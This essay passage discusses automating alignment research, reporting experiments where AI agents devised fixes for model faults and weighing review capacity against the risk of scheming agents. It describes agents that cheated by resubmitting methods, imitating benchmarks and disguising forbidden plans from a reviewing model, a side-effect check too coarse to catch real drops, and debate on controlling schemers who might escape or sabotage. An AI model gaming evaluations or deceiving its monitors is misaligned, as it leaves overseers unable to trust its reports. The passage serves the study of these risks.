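The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. They covered seven of the ten faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, as the researchers acknowledge, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods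 for people to refine.

Another experiment was closer to the situation in the bootstrapping argument. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising against that audit, so the comparison doesn't show that its training data worked almost as well in general.

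These results are good evidence that AI systems can already do useful research on faults that people know how to measure. They are much weaker evidence about divergence, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks where benchmarks could show whether a fix worked. The researchers list eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise, and they warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research.

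Even here, the quality of the evaluation mattered. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, perhaps because the search found methods that suited the benchmark without fixing the fault. Using several benchmarks from different sources seems to have made such methods harder to find. The same approach could help with other research, although several benchmarks can share a mistake.

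The check for side effects had a weakness too. The researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. According to an appendix in the Anthropic blog version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the reported methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They passed because the check could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The researchers acknowledge that passing it rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't certify that nothing has changed. Even though nobody had lied, someone who saw only that every method had passed could easily conclude that the fixes had no side effects.

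Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping random variation would raise its score. In ten, an agent created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one group. None of the methods that the researchers reported for the faults came from these 39 attempts.

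The eight attempts to mislead the reviewer matter for the race argument because the agents that did the useful research were already trying some deception. The attempts were only 0.5% of the total, and the agents described their plans in written reasoning that a monitor could read, so this was far from consistent and competent deception. The researchers warn that an agent more determined to get a high score could manipulate the evaluation or report only its best runs. The 39 cases also include only the cheating that the monitor caught.

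### Speed and the time to review

An agent that did only what a good researcher could do, but much faster, would help alignment research a great deal. Carlsmith's main reason for automating this research is that people are slow and few, and might not finish the work before much more powerful systems arrive. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, while they paid people $150 an hour. On this view, useful research could begin well before divergence, because people could in principle check all of it.

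Whether reviewers would have time to check the work depends on how much longer research takes than review. In a hypothetical example, a project takes a person 400 hours to carry out and 8 hours to check, so one reviewer could check 50 projects in the time it would take to do one. But if agents finish 1,000 projects a month, checking them all takes 8,000 hours, the work of about 50 full-time reviewers. Five reviewers could spend only 48 minutes on each project.

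Bowkis and colleagues give the volume of research as a fifth reason for concern, because reviewers under pressure may check less carefully and a large body of evidence can contain more hidden connections. A human simulator learns from the judgements people make, so if reviewers have 48 minutes for a review that needs eight hours, it learns what passes a 48-minute review. Faster research could therefore bring divergence closer even if the agents knew nothing new.

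Developers could preserve some of the gain by slowing down, or by thoroughly checking a random sample of results and training only on those. But as another commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out, the same AI systems can also speed up capabilities research. If both kinds of research go ten times faster, safety research doesn't get any further ahead. Carlsmith agrees that developers would still need to hold back on capabilities.

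Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments to test how well reviewers catch errors. One team would have an agent hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team would try to find them with the help of AI. Researchers could also give people tasks outside their field and have experts mark their judgements, or test agents on research questions whose answers came out after the agents' training data ends. These experiments would measure how often reviewers miss an error when someone else knows the answer, so they can't directly measure divergence on questions that nobody can answer. Errors that an agent hides on purpose may also be easier or harder to find than unintended ones. But if reviewers missed many of the planted errors, developers would have little reason to think divergence was still far off.

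### Whether a deliberate adversary is still worse

Carlsmith still thinks that missing deliberate sabotage would generally be more serious than missing an unplanned error, which could turn up anywhere, including where it does no harm. A defender of AI control replied to Wentworth that preventing early schemers from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale is clearly valuable and deserves a substantial share of safety research, even if it doesn't solve everything. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems. About eight months after the exchange, he wrote that neither side had properly argued that point.

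A single error in an assessment is probably worse if a schemer put it there. But it also matters how often deliberate and unplanned errors occur, and unplanned errors don't always stay randomly placed. Suppose a company obtains several assessments of a new model and relies on the most reassuring one. As in the example of the 51 plans, this search will tend to pick an assessment whose errors make the model look safe, much as a saboteur's would, even though no agent chose them.

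The two dangers also call for partly different precautions. Secure computers and limits on what an agent can do are useful against a schemer that wants to escape, but they don't correct mistaken arguments. Checking the research thoroughly helps with both. Carlsmith considers using systems that might be schemers for work that people can check well enough to rule out sabotage, but only as a temporary and very dangerous last resort. He is more hopeful about this for experiments than for conceptual research.

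Developers who had good evidence that their agents weren't scheming could relax some of their precautions against sabotage. But they would still need another reason to believe what the agents' research implied about the next system.
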